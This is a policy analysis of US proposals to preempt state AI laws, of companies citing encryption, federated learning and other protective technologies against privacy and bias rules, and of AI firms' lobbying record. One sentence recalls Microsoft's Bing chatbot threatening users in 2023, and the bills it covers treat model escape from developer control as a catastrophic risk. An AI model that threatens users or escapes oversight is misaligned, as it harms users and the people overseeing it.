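Many companies that sell hiring software build on someone else's model. Under the draft, a vendor that fine-tunes the model is developing it, so the state could not require the vendor to test for bias at that stage. A vendor that only adds instructions and a user interface to an unmodified model is probably deploying it. The state could regulate that vendor, even though the two products might look identical to a rejected applicant.

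Under the FRONTIER Act, the employer's duty survives because the savings clause expressly protects civil rights rules on deployers. The developer's duty is harder to classify. The clause protects rules on deployers "provided that no substantive obligations are imposed on developers" in building, testing or releasing models. A developer would cite this condition as proof that Congress meant to free it from state bias tests.

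That argument should fail. A state law that falls outside the savings clause is cancelled only if the preemption clause covers it, and that clause covers only the three listed subjects. A bias test has nothing to do with catastrophic risk, so the better reading is that the state could keep it. One more sentence in the bill could settle the matter, and the sponsors would lose nothing by adding it if their summary accurately describes their intent.

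### The Senate draft and Anthropic's draft

In September 2026, Republican senators John Thune, the majority leader, and Ted Cruz were negotiating a separate bill with Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report on the terms. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care, which would require them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain unsafe models, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court.

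The bill would also override state AI laws, but the senators had published no text, so nobody outside the talks can tell whether that means three acts on frontier models or several hundred acts on everything from chatbots to tenant screening. A duty of care would be a stronger federal standard than the one in either House text, but it would cover only catastrophe. It would therefore be no substitute for a bias test if the preemption were broad.

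Anthropic, which develops Claude, had meanwhile given congressional offices a confidential draft bill, which Politico published on October 16. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of catastrophe. The thresholds for casualties and damage were the same as in California's law, and the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Outside evaluators would assess developers periodically and report any imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours.

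To stop the model, Commerce would then have to petition a federal court and make a detailed case of its own, according to Hashim (2026) in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would cause to the developer, its users and the public. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, the order comes first, and a court could later overturn a final order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

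Anthropic's draft handles preemption much as the FRONTIER Act does. It would cancel state laws that govern frontier AI, such as SB 53, but explicitly preserve state laws on child safety and some other subjects. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, said that it also leaves state whistleblower laws and common-law liability in place, and that ambiguous wording favors the states. If that description is accurate, both versions of the bias test would survive.

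Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the draft made him "viscerally angry" and argued that it would probably make it harder than it is now to get a court order against a dangerous frontier model. Bullock objected that the evaluators could certify themselves and would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

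These complaints that the safety bill is too weak on safety are serious, but they do not support the charge that Anthropic used safety to remove rules on privacy or discrimination. Hashim, who is very critical of the draft, also says its provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research are better than those in the FRONTIER Act.

Cimino replied within days, and *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the reply. Cimino said that preemption should be "narrow, even scalpel-like" and promised new language making clear that states keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model. Cimino defended a meaningful standard of proof for blocking but agreed that it must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power. Cimino also said that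 the draft preserved export controls and other national security powers, which the FRONTIER Act would not fully preserve.

Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who supports strong safety rules, objected that the government must be able to take down a dangerous model before arguing about it, because some mistakes with frontier AI would be impossible to undo. Cimino had compared the draft's procedure to the way the government handles urgent workplace dangers today. Mowshowitz answered that those dangers are ordinary, and that even for them officials can get a temporary court order without notice.

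It is not entirely clear how far the draft reflected what Anthropic wanted. When it leaked, a spokesperson said it contained the proposals Anthropic had been advocating since June, and called them sensible policies. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports that in December the chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he had not read the text and that his team had gone beyond its task. Both statements could be true, but congressional staff who received the draft would reasonably have taken it as what Anthropic wanted, or at least what it would accept.

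House plans in late November would instead keep stronger state laws. The federal standard would be a minimum, so a state could require bias tests from both employers and developers.

| Text | State laws it would cancel | What it saves | Duration | Main things offered in return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft (June) | Laws "specifically regulating the development" of any AI model | Laws on use and deployment, general laws, common-law claims | Three years | Safety plans, incident reports, licensed auditors, notice of AI-related layoffs |
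| FRONTIER Act (July) | New duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports | General laws, rules on deployers, protection of minors, state purchasing rules | Permanent | Minimum standards for safety plans, licensed verifiers, emergency orders |
| Senate draft (September) | State AI laws, with no published definition | Not public | Not public | Duty of care, power to block models |
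| Anthropic's draft (October) | Laws governing frontier AI, and state orders suspending a model over catastrophic risk | Child safety, whistleblower laws, common-law liability | Apparently permanent | Outside evaluators, security rules, court orders against dangerous models |

Of these four, only the June draft would clearly displace rules on present harms. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would mainly replace state safety laws with a federal one, although the FRONTIER Act's loose wording on incidents makes its reach arguable. The Senate draft could fit either description. Obernolte and Trahan moved from the broad clause to the narrow one in seven weeks, while adding stronger safety powers. So a federal safety law can work without cancelling rules on discrimination or training data, and its sponsors can drop that part if enough people object.

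### One national rule or many

Supporters of preemption say a single national standard helps innovation and spares companies from having to follow different rules in different states. *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, an analysis from the center-right think tank American Action Forum, reports this argument but also raises the question of whether the June draft leaves enough room to address other AI issues.

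The argument against a patchwork of state laws is strongest for catastrophic risk. A developer trains a frontier model once and releases it nationwide on the same day, so it cannot sensibly run one safety program for California and another for Illinois. So far, though, the burden looks small. The three state laws on frontier models are nearly identical, and where they differ a company can usually follow the strictest. The argument depends mostly on what other states might do later.

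Bullock makes a better case for federal law, based on capacity. If AI becomes a serious national security problem within a few years, the federal government will have to handle it, and an agency cannot build the necessary expertise in months. States have much less capacity. Illinois gives no agency explicit power to write detailed rules for its annual audits. California can do little about a company that complies with SB 53 by publishing a vague safety plan, as Bullock says Elon Musk's xAI has done. A federal agency could set minimum standards for both audits and safety plans.

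This is a good argument for a federal safety law, and for replacing state safety laws with it. Bullock would accept that one-for-one exchange. But the argument does not justify cancelling a law on training data, because stopping California from asking what went into a model does not help a government prevent bioweapons attacks. Bullock, whose own work is on catastrophic risk, opposed the June draft as written because its preemption was too broad.

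According to MacKenzie's *Reps. Trahan, Obernolte Propose Bill to Preempt State AI Laws*, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objected to the June draft on civil rights and children's safety, and also warned that it put state protections for artists at risk. ARI's president, Brad Carson, said that the bill would turn the current floor into a federal ceiling. That description is fair for catastrophic risk, but it understates the bill's effect on ordinary models, because the draft has no federal standard for how companies develop them. States would be unable to regulate that development, and so far nobody else would be regulating it.

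In Massachusetts, Trahan's home state, ARI, Encode, the consumer group Public Citizen, the progressive group Demand Progress and others had campaigned together against preemption, gathering thousands of petitions from voters. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that labor unions and consumer advocates also objected to the draft, and that House Democrats rejected it within hours of its release. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) notes that industry groups had complaints too.

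"A national AI standard should protect at least as much as it preempts," Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Roll Call. The June draft fails this standard on training data and on bias testing by developers, where it would remove protections without replacing them with anything of equal force. The FRONTIER Act does much better, because its federal duties cover the subjects it takes from the states, and its minimum standards and emergency orders go further than any of the three state laws.

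Trahan's office answered such objections in June by saying that the three-year limit would force Congress to return to the subject, and that state attorneys general would share in enforcing the federal rules. Shared enforcement is valuable because a federal administration with little interest in AI safety could not quietly let the law go unenforced. But attorneys general can enforce only the rules that exist. Bullock worries more about losing the laws that states would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029, when the risks may be easier to see and the politics may be quite different. Congress might also extend the preemption after three years without improving the standard.

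The FRONTIER Act has the same difficulty in a narrower form. Its duties apply only to models above a threshold of computing power, which the under secretary could raise but not lower. Suppose that in 2029 researchers find that much smaller models can help an amateur make a biological weapon. States could not require the developers of those models to disclose the danger or submit to audits, because the preemption covers catastrophic risk from AI models of any size. The under secretary could not extend the federal duties to those developers either, so both the states and the under secretary would have to wait for Congress to act.

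## How are safety and privacy technologies used to argue against data and discrimination rules?

The federal drafts would remove state rules by statute, but a company can sometimes get a similar result without one by adopting a protective technology and then arguing that an existing rule no longer applies to it or that a proposed rule is unnecessary. Yew and Judge study this tactic in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, using "AI safety" broadly to include privacy and fairness as well as dangerous capabilities. They examine six technologies: encryption, federated learning, synthetic data, open model releases, evaluations and alignment techniques.

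### Avoidance and change

The framework comes from the law professor Tim Wu, who argued in *When Code Isn't Law* (2003) that a group that dislikes a law can either change it or avoid it. Changing it mostly means lobbying and lawsuits. For example, in the early 1990s, after several deaths, the US Food and Drug Administration proposed to regulate dietary supplements like drugs, and the industry lobbied Congress into limiting the agency's authority.

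Avoidance leaves the law as it is but makes punishment less likely. Some of it is plain evasion, such as buying a radar detector to speed. A subtler kind, which legal scholars call avoision, complies with a law's wording while defeating its purpose. One of Wu's examples is a pornographer who, worried about decency laws, publishes his photographs alongside essays on sex in marriage.

Wu's main example was music file-sharing. Copyright owners had relied on suing the few businesses that could distribute copies on a large scale, so programmers built networks such as KaZaA that worked without such businesses. The owners then had to pursue many individual users. Wu thought few other laws had a weakness so easy to exploit.

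Privacy law may be one of them, because most of it applies only to personal data. A company that can show its data isn't personal escapes nearly all of the law. Yew and Judge class encryption, federated learning and synthetic data as avoidance for roughly this reason. They class the other three technologies as change, which extends Wu's idea, since Wu treated code only as a way to avoid law.

The comparison with file-sharing is imperfect because Wu thought code was most useful to people too disorganized to lobby, such as young music fans. Google and OpenAI can lobby, so for them a technology serves as an extra argument to regulators.

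### Encryption and the Mastercard data

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender and recipient have the keys, so even the company that carries a message cannot read it. Yew and Judge point out that this also spares the company from answering government demands for messages. Most users would probably welcome that side effect.

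Their better example is Google's purchase of Mastercard transaction data. Bloomberg News' *MasterCard, Google tracked retail sales* (2018) revealed that Google had paid millions of dollars for the data so that advertisers could find out whether people who saw an ad online later bought something in a shop. The companies had negotiated for about four years, and selected advertisers had been using the tool for a year. Neither company had told the public, and most of Mastercard's 2 billion cardholders didn't know about it. Google had said in 2017 that unnamed partners gave it access to about 70 percent of US credit and debit cards.

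In its defense, Google said its "double-blind encryption technology" prevented both sides from seeing personally identifiable information about each other's users. Mastercard would not discuss Google specifically but said it provided no individual transactions.

Google researchers Ion, Kreuter and colleagues later explained in *On Deploying Secure Computing* how a system of this kind works. The paper does not name Mastercard, but *Faster Secure Comparisons with Offline Phase for Efficient Private Set Intersection* (2022) identifies it as a partner in Google's use of the technique. One party has a list of people who saw an ad, and the other has a list of people who bought the product and how much each spent. Each party turns the identifiers on its list into large numbers and raises them to a secret power, *a* for one party and *b* for the other. They then exchange lists, and each applies its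 own power to the other's numbers. Because (xᵃ)ᵇ equals (xᵇ)ᵃ, a person on both lists ends up with the same number on each, so the parties can count the matches. Shuffling the lists hides who the matches are. A second kind of encryption lets a computer add up the spending without decrypting any individual amount.

Suppose 100,000 people saw an ad for a lawnmower and 300 of them bought one for $400. Both parties would learn that there were 300 buyers, and one would also learn that they spent $120,000 in total, but neither would learn who the buyers were.

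This is real protection, but it works only if both parties follow the steps honestly. The total for a group of one also reveals that person's spending, so the parties may need to set a minimum group size or add random noise. Ion and colleagues leave both optional.

Yew and Judge write that the deal let Google gather "even more granular data about its users". That seems too strong if Google used the published method, which gives only counts and totals. Their claim that the encryption also served a commercial purpose is better supported, because each company could sell or buy an insight without exposing its database to the other. Ion and colleagues list a "strong business benefit" among the conditions that made the project worthwhile.

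Encryption works well to keep people at Google from learning what a particular person bought, but it doesn't address the objection that cardholders were never asked. *Google Purchase Tracking*, by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), describes the advocacy group's July 2017 complaint to the FTC that Google was keeping its algorithm and its partners secret and misleading people about how to opt out. According to Bloomberg News, several people inside Google had also objected that cardholders had no obvious way to opt out.

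US regulators have since rejected the broad version of the legal argument. In July 2024, FTC staff wrote that hashing, which turns an email address into a fixed string of characters, does not make data anonymous, because the same address always produces the same string. The agency had alleged that BetterHelp, an online counseling service, sent Facebook hashed email addresses knowing that Facebook would work out whose they were. Google's method is stronger than simple hashing because neither party can match the data alone. But that November, FTC staff wrote that a disclosure that would be illegal by other means is still illegal through a "data clean room", a service in which companies compare customer lists under agreed restrictions.

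The argument has more legal support in Europe. National Law Review, a legal news site, explains that under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, data can count as anonymous for a recipient who has no means of identifying the people in it. The same encrypted file might therefore be personal data for the company that made it but fall outside the law for the company that received it.

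### Federated learning and the draft AI Act

Federated learning lets a company train a model without collecting the training data in one place. To improve a phone keyboard, for example, the company sends its current model to many phones. Each phone trains its copy on what the owner has typed and sends back only the changes to the model's weights. A server averages these changes, updates the model and repeats the process. The typed text stays on the phones, although the weight changes can reveal something about it unless the company adds further protection.

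Hospitals can use the same method to train a diagnostic model together without exchanging patient records. Yew and Judge cite the researchers Tomer Shadmy and Katrina Ligett, who think a central incentive for using the technique is that a company can learn from personal data it could not easily collect for legal or ethical reasons. Data protection law usually regulates whoever collects or processes data, but with this technique the user's own phone does much of the processing. The technique could also weaken copyright, because an author would struggle to prove that a developer used her book if the developer had never held the whole dataset.

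Google made a related argument in 2021, when the European Commission asked for comments on the draft AI Act. Article 10 of the draft required developers of high-risk systems, which included hiring software, to use representative training data and examine it for possible bias. Article 64 gave authorities access to the datasets. According to Yew and Judge, Google wanted the law to prioritize privacy-enhancing technologies such as federated learning. It warned that these technologies would make it difficult to "demonstrate compliance with dataset requirements" or to "provide direct access to datasets".

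This is the paper's clearest case of a company citing a protective technology against a discrimination rule. In the earlier example of the Chicago woman with a six-year gap in her résumé, if the vendor had trained its hiring software on files that stayed with 500 different employers, an inspector could not open one dataset and check how the software treated mothers with similar gaps.

Google was right that a company cannot hand over data it doesn't have, but the company can still measure that data. Google's *Responsible Development And Use of Privacy Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes how the company used these techniques to find, in two days, 3,600 Indonesian words missing from its phone keyboard. Each of the 500 employers could likewise count the women in its files and how many of them it had hired, and send back only the totals. Traits that the files don't record, such as race, would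 be harder to count, but that is also true when all the data is on one server. The technical conflict was therefore a weak reason to excuse companies from showing compliance, though a good reason to let them show it in another way.

Google did not win an express exemption for these technologies in the final Act, according to Yew and Judge, although they note that the duty to summarize training data allows for trade secrets. By 2025 Google's public position was more modest. It asked governments for clearer rules and incentives, but said privacy technologies were no "blank check" for otherwise wrongful uses of data and warned against "privacy washing", the false promise of protection.

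In a statement on proposed changes to EU data law, the European AI Forum (EAIF, 2026) objected to a requirement that developers detect and remove especially sensitive data, including data about health and religion. It argued that detecting such data already counts as processing it, and asked lawmakers to rely instead on tested safeguards, including privacy-enhancing technologies. The conflict is real, but lawmakers could easily fix it by permitting the search. The forum still supported some restrictions, and asked lawmakers to ensure that an exemption for biometric checks could never cover remote identification in public places.

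### Synthetic data

Developers make synthetic data by training a program on real records and having it generate artificial ones with similar patterns. For example, a hospital could share records of 10,000 invented patients, with ages and illnesses correlated much as they are in its real patients. No artificial record should describe a real person, unless the program has memorized a real record. Developers can also generate extra examples of groups that are rare in the real data, which may reduce bias.

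Yew and Judge describe two arguments for placing such data outside privacy law. The first is that the company generated the data rather than collecting it. The second is that the data identifies nobody, and they quote a textbook that concludes that privacy regulations "would not apply". The second argument is a good one for the finished dataset, if it really identifies nobody, but it fails for the earlier step, in which the developer used real patients' records to train the generator.

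The copyright argument is similar. The US Copyright Office has denied protection to AI output that has no human author, so a developer might train a new model on generated pictures that nobody owns. One critic calls this "copyright laundering". Adobe advertised its image generator, Firefly, as designed not to infringe copyright, but its training data included pictures from Midjourney, another generator. Midjourney was trained on real images, and the lack of copyright in its pictures does not settle whether it was entitled to copy the originals.

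Synthetic data can also protect privacy well and still reproduce discrimination. If an employer's past decisions favored men, a generator that faithfully copies the patterns in those decisions will copy the preference. A hiring model trained on the synthetic data could then reject women unfairly, even if it revealed nothing about any past applicant. A law that exempted synthetic data from all dataset rules because it protects privacy would therefore remove a check on bias that the data may still contain.

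### Open models, evaluations and alignment

Yew and Judge argue that the other three technologies help companies influence what the law says. One of them, open release, lets anyone download a model's weights. In its 2021 comments, Google asked the EU to clarify that the AI Act did not cover open-source software, because such software was "critically important to AI innovation". The final Act partly exempts free and open-source systems. Yew and Judge add that companies can exploit the vagueness of the term "open source". Meta, for example, applies it to its Llama models, although critics dispute this. Open Future's *AI Act fails to set meaningful dataset transparency standards for open source* criticizes the Act for requiring too little information about training data in return for the exemption.

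But the exemption does not cover high-risk systems, so a vendor cannot avoid the rules on hiring software by publishing its model. Nonprofits also wanted the Act to support open source. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, published *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act* with three other nonprofits and two companies, GitHub and Hugging Face. The paper argues that open access lets outsiders examine models for bias and safety problems, and Google's interest in the exemption doesn't refute that.

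Evaluations have more to do with catastrophic risk. One might test whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published voluntary frameworks built on "if-then commitments", in which a company promises certain safeguards if a model reaches a given level of capability.

Yew and Judge notice that companies describe these tests as rigorous in their own frameworks but call the science immature when they write to governments. In the frameworks, Anthropic writes of "strong evidence" and OpenAI of "science-backed" evaluations. In comments to the US government in 2023, however, OpenAI called the science "nascent" and suggested that officials work on improving the tests. In 2024 Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote about SB 1047, the California safety bill that came before SB 53, that the immaturity of the science was "a reason not to legislate too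 prescriptively, too early".

This can create a loop. Because the science is immature, more research is needed, and the companies help fund it. That research makes voluntary commitments more credible, so they seem sufficient while everyone waits for the science to mature.

The two descriptions conflict less than they seem to. A company can sensibly use a rough test to decide when to be careful because it can replace the test next month, while a legislature may need years to change one written into law. This is an argument against laws that prescribe particular tests, but not against laws that require companies to publish their methods and report what goes wrong. California, New York and Illinois later enacted laws roughly of the second kind. The voluntary frameworks therefore did not permanently prevent binding law, but they did shape it, since companies still choose the tests.

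More fundamentally, this episode is hard to use as evidence of displacement because Amodei was objecting to parts of a bill on catastrophic risk, and no privacy or discrimination rule was at stake. It shows a company using the state of safety science to argue for a weaker safety law.

Developers use alignment techniques to train a model to behave as they intend. Usually, people judge the model's answers and the training rewards the kind they prefer. Anthropic's Constitutional AI has a model do much of the judging, guided by written principles. Yew and Judge worry that calling this automatic hides the workers who still prepare and check data, and makes it harder to say who is responsible when something goes wrong. As an example of official influence, they cite documents in which the European Parliament's archive unit says Constitutional AI "ensures" that the system follows its rules. The unit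 was certainly overconfident, but Yew and Judge do not identify a law that anyone weakened as a result.

### Demands for more evidence

Companies and officials can also oppose rules by citing scientific uncertainty, which requires no protective technology. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) examines the demand that legislators wait for better evidence, with examples involving both catastrophic and present harms. Representative Zoe Lofgren and several colleagues opposed SB 1047 partly because there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties. Jacob Helberg, an adviser at Stanford, dismissed action on AI discrimination as "a solution in search of a problem".

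The tobacco and fossil fuel industries used similar demands for more evidence to delay regulation long after it was needed. Casper and colleagues print three unlabeled quotations, one from a doctor's testimony to Congress about tobacco in 1965, one from a 1990 paper against climate action and one from the Lofgren letter, and invite readers to guess which is which. The quotations are harder to tell apart than they should be. Still, similar wording is weak evidence of similar motives, because an honest skeptic would also ask for more evidence.

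Their better argument is about where evidence comes from. Companies hold much of it and can choose to publish only what suits them. Microsoft, for example, never published a report explaining what happened when its Bing chatbot threatened users in February 2023. Some harms are also hard to measure. Developers can fairly easily stop a model from openly insulting a group, but subtler bias in its associations persists, so legislators who wait for clear measurements may hear mostly about the open insults. For unprecedented disasters, there may be no direct evidence until one happens.

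Casper and colleagues separate substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In food law, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They accept that poor evidence can justify postponing substantive rules, but see it as a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce information. They list 15 process rules for AI, including incident reports, outside risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers. In February 2025 the United States had only one of them fully in place, a government AI institute.

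The same distinction is also useful for discrimination rules. A legislator who doubts that hiring software is biased has a good reason to require employers to test it, because the tests would show whether she is right.

Companies might object that 15 new duties are a heavy burden, or that disclosure will lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues reply that leading developers have already promised to carry out the most demanding of these duties, and that stricter rules would follow only if the evidence persuaded people. The reply about stricter rules is convincing. The reply about the burden works for OpenAI, but much less well for an employer with 40 staff that has promised nothing and would have to pay for a bias audit.

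### How far the evidence goes

Yew and Judge do not assess how well these technologies protect people. This makes their account harder to refute, but it omits what a regulator most needs to know. Avoiding a law is a problem when the harm continues after the law stops applying, but not when a factory avoids a smoke tax by switching to a cleaner fuel. In the Mastercard case, the danger of exposing individual purchases largely went away, but the lack of consent remained.

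They also rely on examples from company statements, public submissions and news reports, which cannot show how many companies adopt encryption for legal advantage or how often regulators accept the argument. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) takes a more quantitative approach to a related subject, the evidence that public comments bring into federal AI policymaking. Part of the paper covers information capture, in which regulated companies gain control over decisions through the volume and complexity of what they submit. A similar count of arguments based on privacy technology would show whether Google's 2021 comments were typical.

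Most of Yew and Judge's examples concern privacy and fairness, and catastrophe plays a small part in them. Google appealed to privacy in its comments on the AI Act, so that example fails the first condition of the test for using safety against other rules, which is an appeal to preventing catastrophe. Evaluations and alignment are much closer to catastrophic risk, but for these Yew and Judge do not identify a privacy or discrimination rule that anyone gave up. Their paper is better evidence for the broader claim, that companies use protective technology to argue for lighter regulation, than for the claim that they use catastrophic risk this way.

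Privacy can also be an argument against sharing data. When the EU proposed making Google share search data with rivals, Google's leading specialist in differential privacy (adding noise to data to protect individuals) warned that the planned anonymization could be undone in two hours, according to The Next Web, a technology news site. In 2018 Google had said the opposite about its card data, that nobody could identify the people in it. Both statements may be true, since totals from an encrypted match reveal far less than individual search histories, and privacy does sometimes conflict with other rules. But both statements suited Google's business, so outsiders need to be able to check such technical claims. They could not in 2017, when Google refused to explain its encryption because it was seeking a patent, according to EPIC.

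## What have AI companies supported and opposed?

Most large AI companies now say they want some public oversight of catastrophic risk. But many have changed position since 2023, and they disagree about what should happen to state laws on other harms. Their letters, submissions and policy papers show much of this. Private lobbying is harder to see, and some companies let trade groups oppose rules for them.

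### The AI Act and SB 1047

In May 2023 OpenAI's leaders called for an international authority over superintelligence. A month later *Time* magazine published a paper in which OpenAI had told European officials that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. The draft AI Act's rules on biased training data applied to high-risk systems, such as hiring software. Under OpenAI's argument, a company that turned GPT-3 into a hiring product would have had to follow those rules, but OpenAI would not. Google and Microsoft made similar arguments in their lobbying. OpenAI was warning about catastrophe while resisting duties on present harms, but it did not use the risk of catastrophe as an argument against those duties.

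The next big fight was over California's SB 1047, a safety bill that state senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024. It covered models that used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety protocols, hire outside auditors every year and be able to shut a model down in an emergency. The bill defined catastrophe as a mass-casualty event or at least $500 million in damage, and did not regulate privacy or discrimination.

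Google and Meta opposed California's AI safety bill. A Microsoft lobbyist told Lovely that the company was neutral but preferred a national law (*California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*, 2024). TechNet, a trade group whose members included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, argued that the federal government was already dealing with AI safety. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that had invested in OpenAI, opposed the bill most strongly. It said developers would have to certify that their models could not cause harm, but the bill asked for "reasonable assurance", and its text explained that this did not mean certainty.

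OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, also argued for federal rules "rather than a patchwork of state laws" in a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom, as The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic split over new AI law targeting catastrophic risks* reports. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticized any specific provision and that Congress had not yet acted.

Anthropic offered to support the bill if the legislature amended it. It wanted companies to design their own safety plans and the state to hold them liable if a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe, instead of penalizing them beforehand. The legislature made most of these changes. Obsolete's *The Tech Industry is the Biggest Blocker to Meaningful AI Safety Regulations* cites the AI safety researcher Michael Cohen, who says Anthropic also asked for weaker whistleblower protections and optional auditors but did not get them. Anthropic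 then told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, endorsed the bill outright, but Newsom vetoed it.

Obsolete, a newsletter that Lovely also writes, argues that this nearly uniform opposition is hard to reconcile with the idea that the industry promotes fears of catastrophe as a distraction. Many opponents of SB 1047 even praised bills on AI's immediate harms, so in 2024 regulating present harms was the respectable alternative to a safety law. This is a good argument against the claim that companies wanted binding laws on catastrophe. But a company could still offer the government something weaker than a law in return for relief from state regulation, as OpenAI did seven months later.

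### The March 2025 submissions

In early 2025, while state legislatures were considering more than 700 AI bills, the Trump administration asked for advice on a national AI Action Plan. OpenAI asked the administration to consider giving AI companies some relief from state rules "in exchange for voluntary access to models", in the words of a Bloomberg report carried by Insurance Journal (2025). OpenAI called this "a tightly-scoped framework for voluntary partnership", according to IAPP's *A look at stakeholder input for the White House AI Action Plan*.

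Under the deal, the government would test new models and compare them with foreign ones, while the companies would get government contracts and warnings about security threats. Meyer (2025) notes in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation* that most leading companies had already volunteered for such testing under President Biden. So the states would have lost powers while the federal government gained little new.

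OpenAI's submission comes closer to a written bargain than any other company document. OpenAI offered cooperation on dangerous capabilities and asked for protection from state laws in general, not only those on catastrophe. But the cooperation was voluntary and a company can withdraw from such an arrangement, so it was hardly public oversight. OpenAI's main argument was also about China. Fortune (2025) reported that Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, wrote that the plan would neutralize the advantage China might gain from "overly burdensome state laws" on American companies. The submission is better evidence that OpenAI used national security to argue for preemption than that it used the fear of catastrophe.

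In a post about its submission, Google urged the federal government to preempt "a chaotic patchwork of state-level rules on frontier AI development" and to base regulation of AI uses on existing rules. It was open to federal rules on particular applications, as long as they did not hold developers responsible for other people's misuse. It also asked for a federal privacy law that would override state privacy laws, which it said affect the AI industry too.

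In its privacy request, Google was plainly asking Congress to remove state rules on a present harm. It also wanted privacy laws to automatically exempt publicly available information, which could help a company like Clearview AI, depending on the wording. But Google did not say that state privacy laws made catastrophes more likely, or offer frontier oversight in return for their removal. It put both requests in one submission because the government had asked for its views on AI policy as a whole.

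Anthropic asked for a strong federal role in testing models for security risks, tighter controls on chip exports, and close monitoring of the labor market. Microsoft had published only its views on chip exports by the deadline, and Meta did not publicize its proposals.

### The 2025 moratorium

Congress then considered the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz supported it, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and other AI giants stand on regulation*. Lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta urged the Senate to pass it, and trade groups including TechNet favored preemption. Anthropic opposed the moratorium.

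Anyone who supported the moratorium was opposing state rules on present harms, even if they never mentioned those rules. But the moratorium would also have blocked state laws on catastrophic risk, such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act, so support for it is poor evidence of a safety bargain.

Trade groups kept making this argument after the moratorium failed. NetChoice (2025) told the White House in October that a "50-state patchwork" of AI laws would create "impossible compliance burdens". That objection applies equally to state laws requiring safety audits and those requiring bias tests.

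### From SB 53 to Massachusetts

SB 53 was much weaker than SB 1047, but the companies still disagreed about it. Anthropic endorsed the bill, noting that it would formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier developers already followed. Meta called it a step in the right direction, but only after the legislature had passed it.

In August 2025, while the bill was pending, OpenAI (2025) asked Newsom to treat a developer as compliant with state requirements if it had a safety agreement with a federal agency or had signed the EU's code of practice for AI models. It warned against creating a "CEQA for AI innovation", referring to an environmental law that has made housing much harder to build in California.

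The European part of this request was fairly reasonable, because the EU code has its own requirements on safety plans and incidents. The federal part would have let OpenAI follow a voluntary testing agreement instead of a state law. SB 53 lets an employee go to court if her company punishes her for reporting a danger, a protection that federal tests of a model's national security risks don't provide.

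A year later, Lehane (2026) wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI "has supported" SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. This is true of 2026, when OpenAI listed all three in its public policy agenda (OpenAI, 2026). It is less accurate for 2025, when OpenAI's support would have helped SB 53 most but the company was asking for an alternative to complying with it.

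In New York, trade groups representing Amazon, Google and Meta opposed the RAISE Act. Jack Clark, who led Anthropic's policy work, criticized an early version, but Anthropic later supported the law.

OpenAI changed direction fastest in Illinois. In April 2026 it backed SB 3444, a bill that would have shielded developers from liability for catastrophes. Fortune (2026) reported that Cesar Fernandez, who handles state policy for Anthropic, called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Anthropic supported a rival bill requiring developers to publish plans for public safety and child protection. By May OpenAI was endorsing the approach that became SB 315, with mandatory outside audits. The endorsement pleasantly surprised Nathan Calvin of Encode. In June OpenAI wrote that liability rules should not include "blanket safe harbors".

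Under this strategy, which Lehane calls "reverse federalism", states pass matching safety laws that Congress later turns into a national one. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* describes these as laws "that the industry can live with". But in July 2026 Lehane warned states against going further, writing in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) that extra provisions could lead to "policy creep" and that states should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts.

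That month, the Massachusetts Senate passed a requirement that tested how far OpenAI's support went. Outside organizations would have to review the catastrophic risks of leading models at least every 120 days and publish their findings. Illinois requires one audit a year, mostly to check whether a company keeps its own promises. The Massachusetts reviewers would assess the danger themselves, although the state could not use their findings to halt development.

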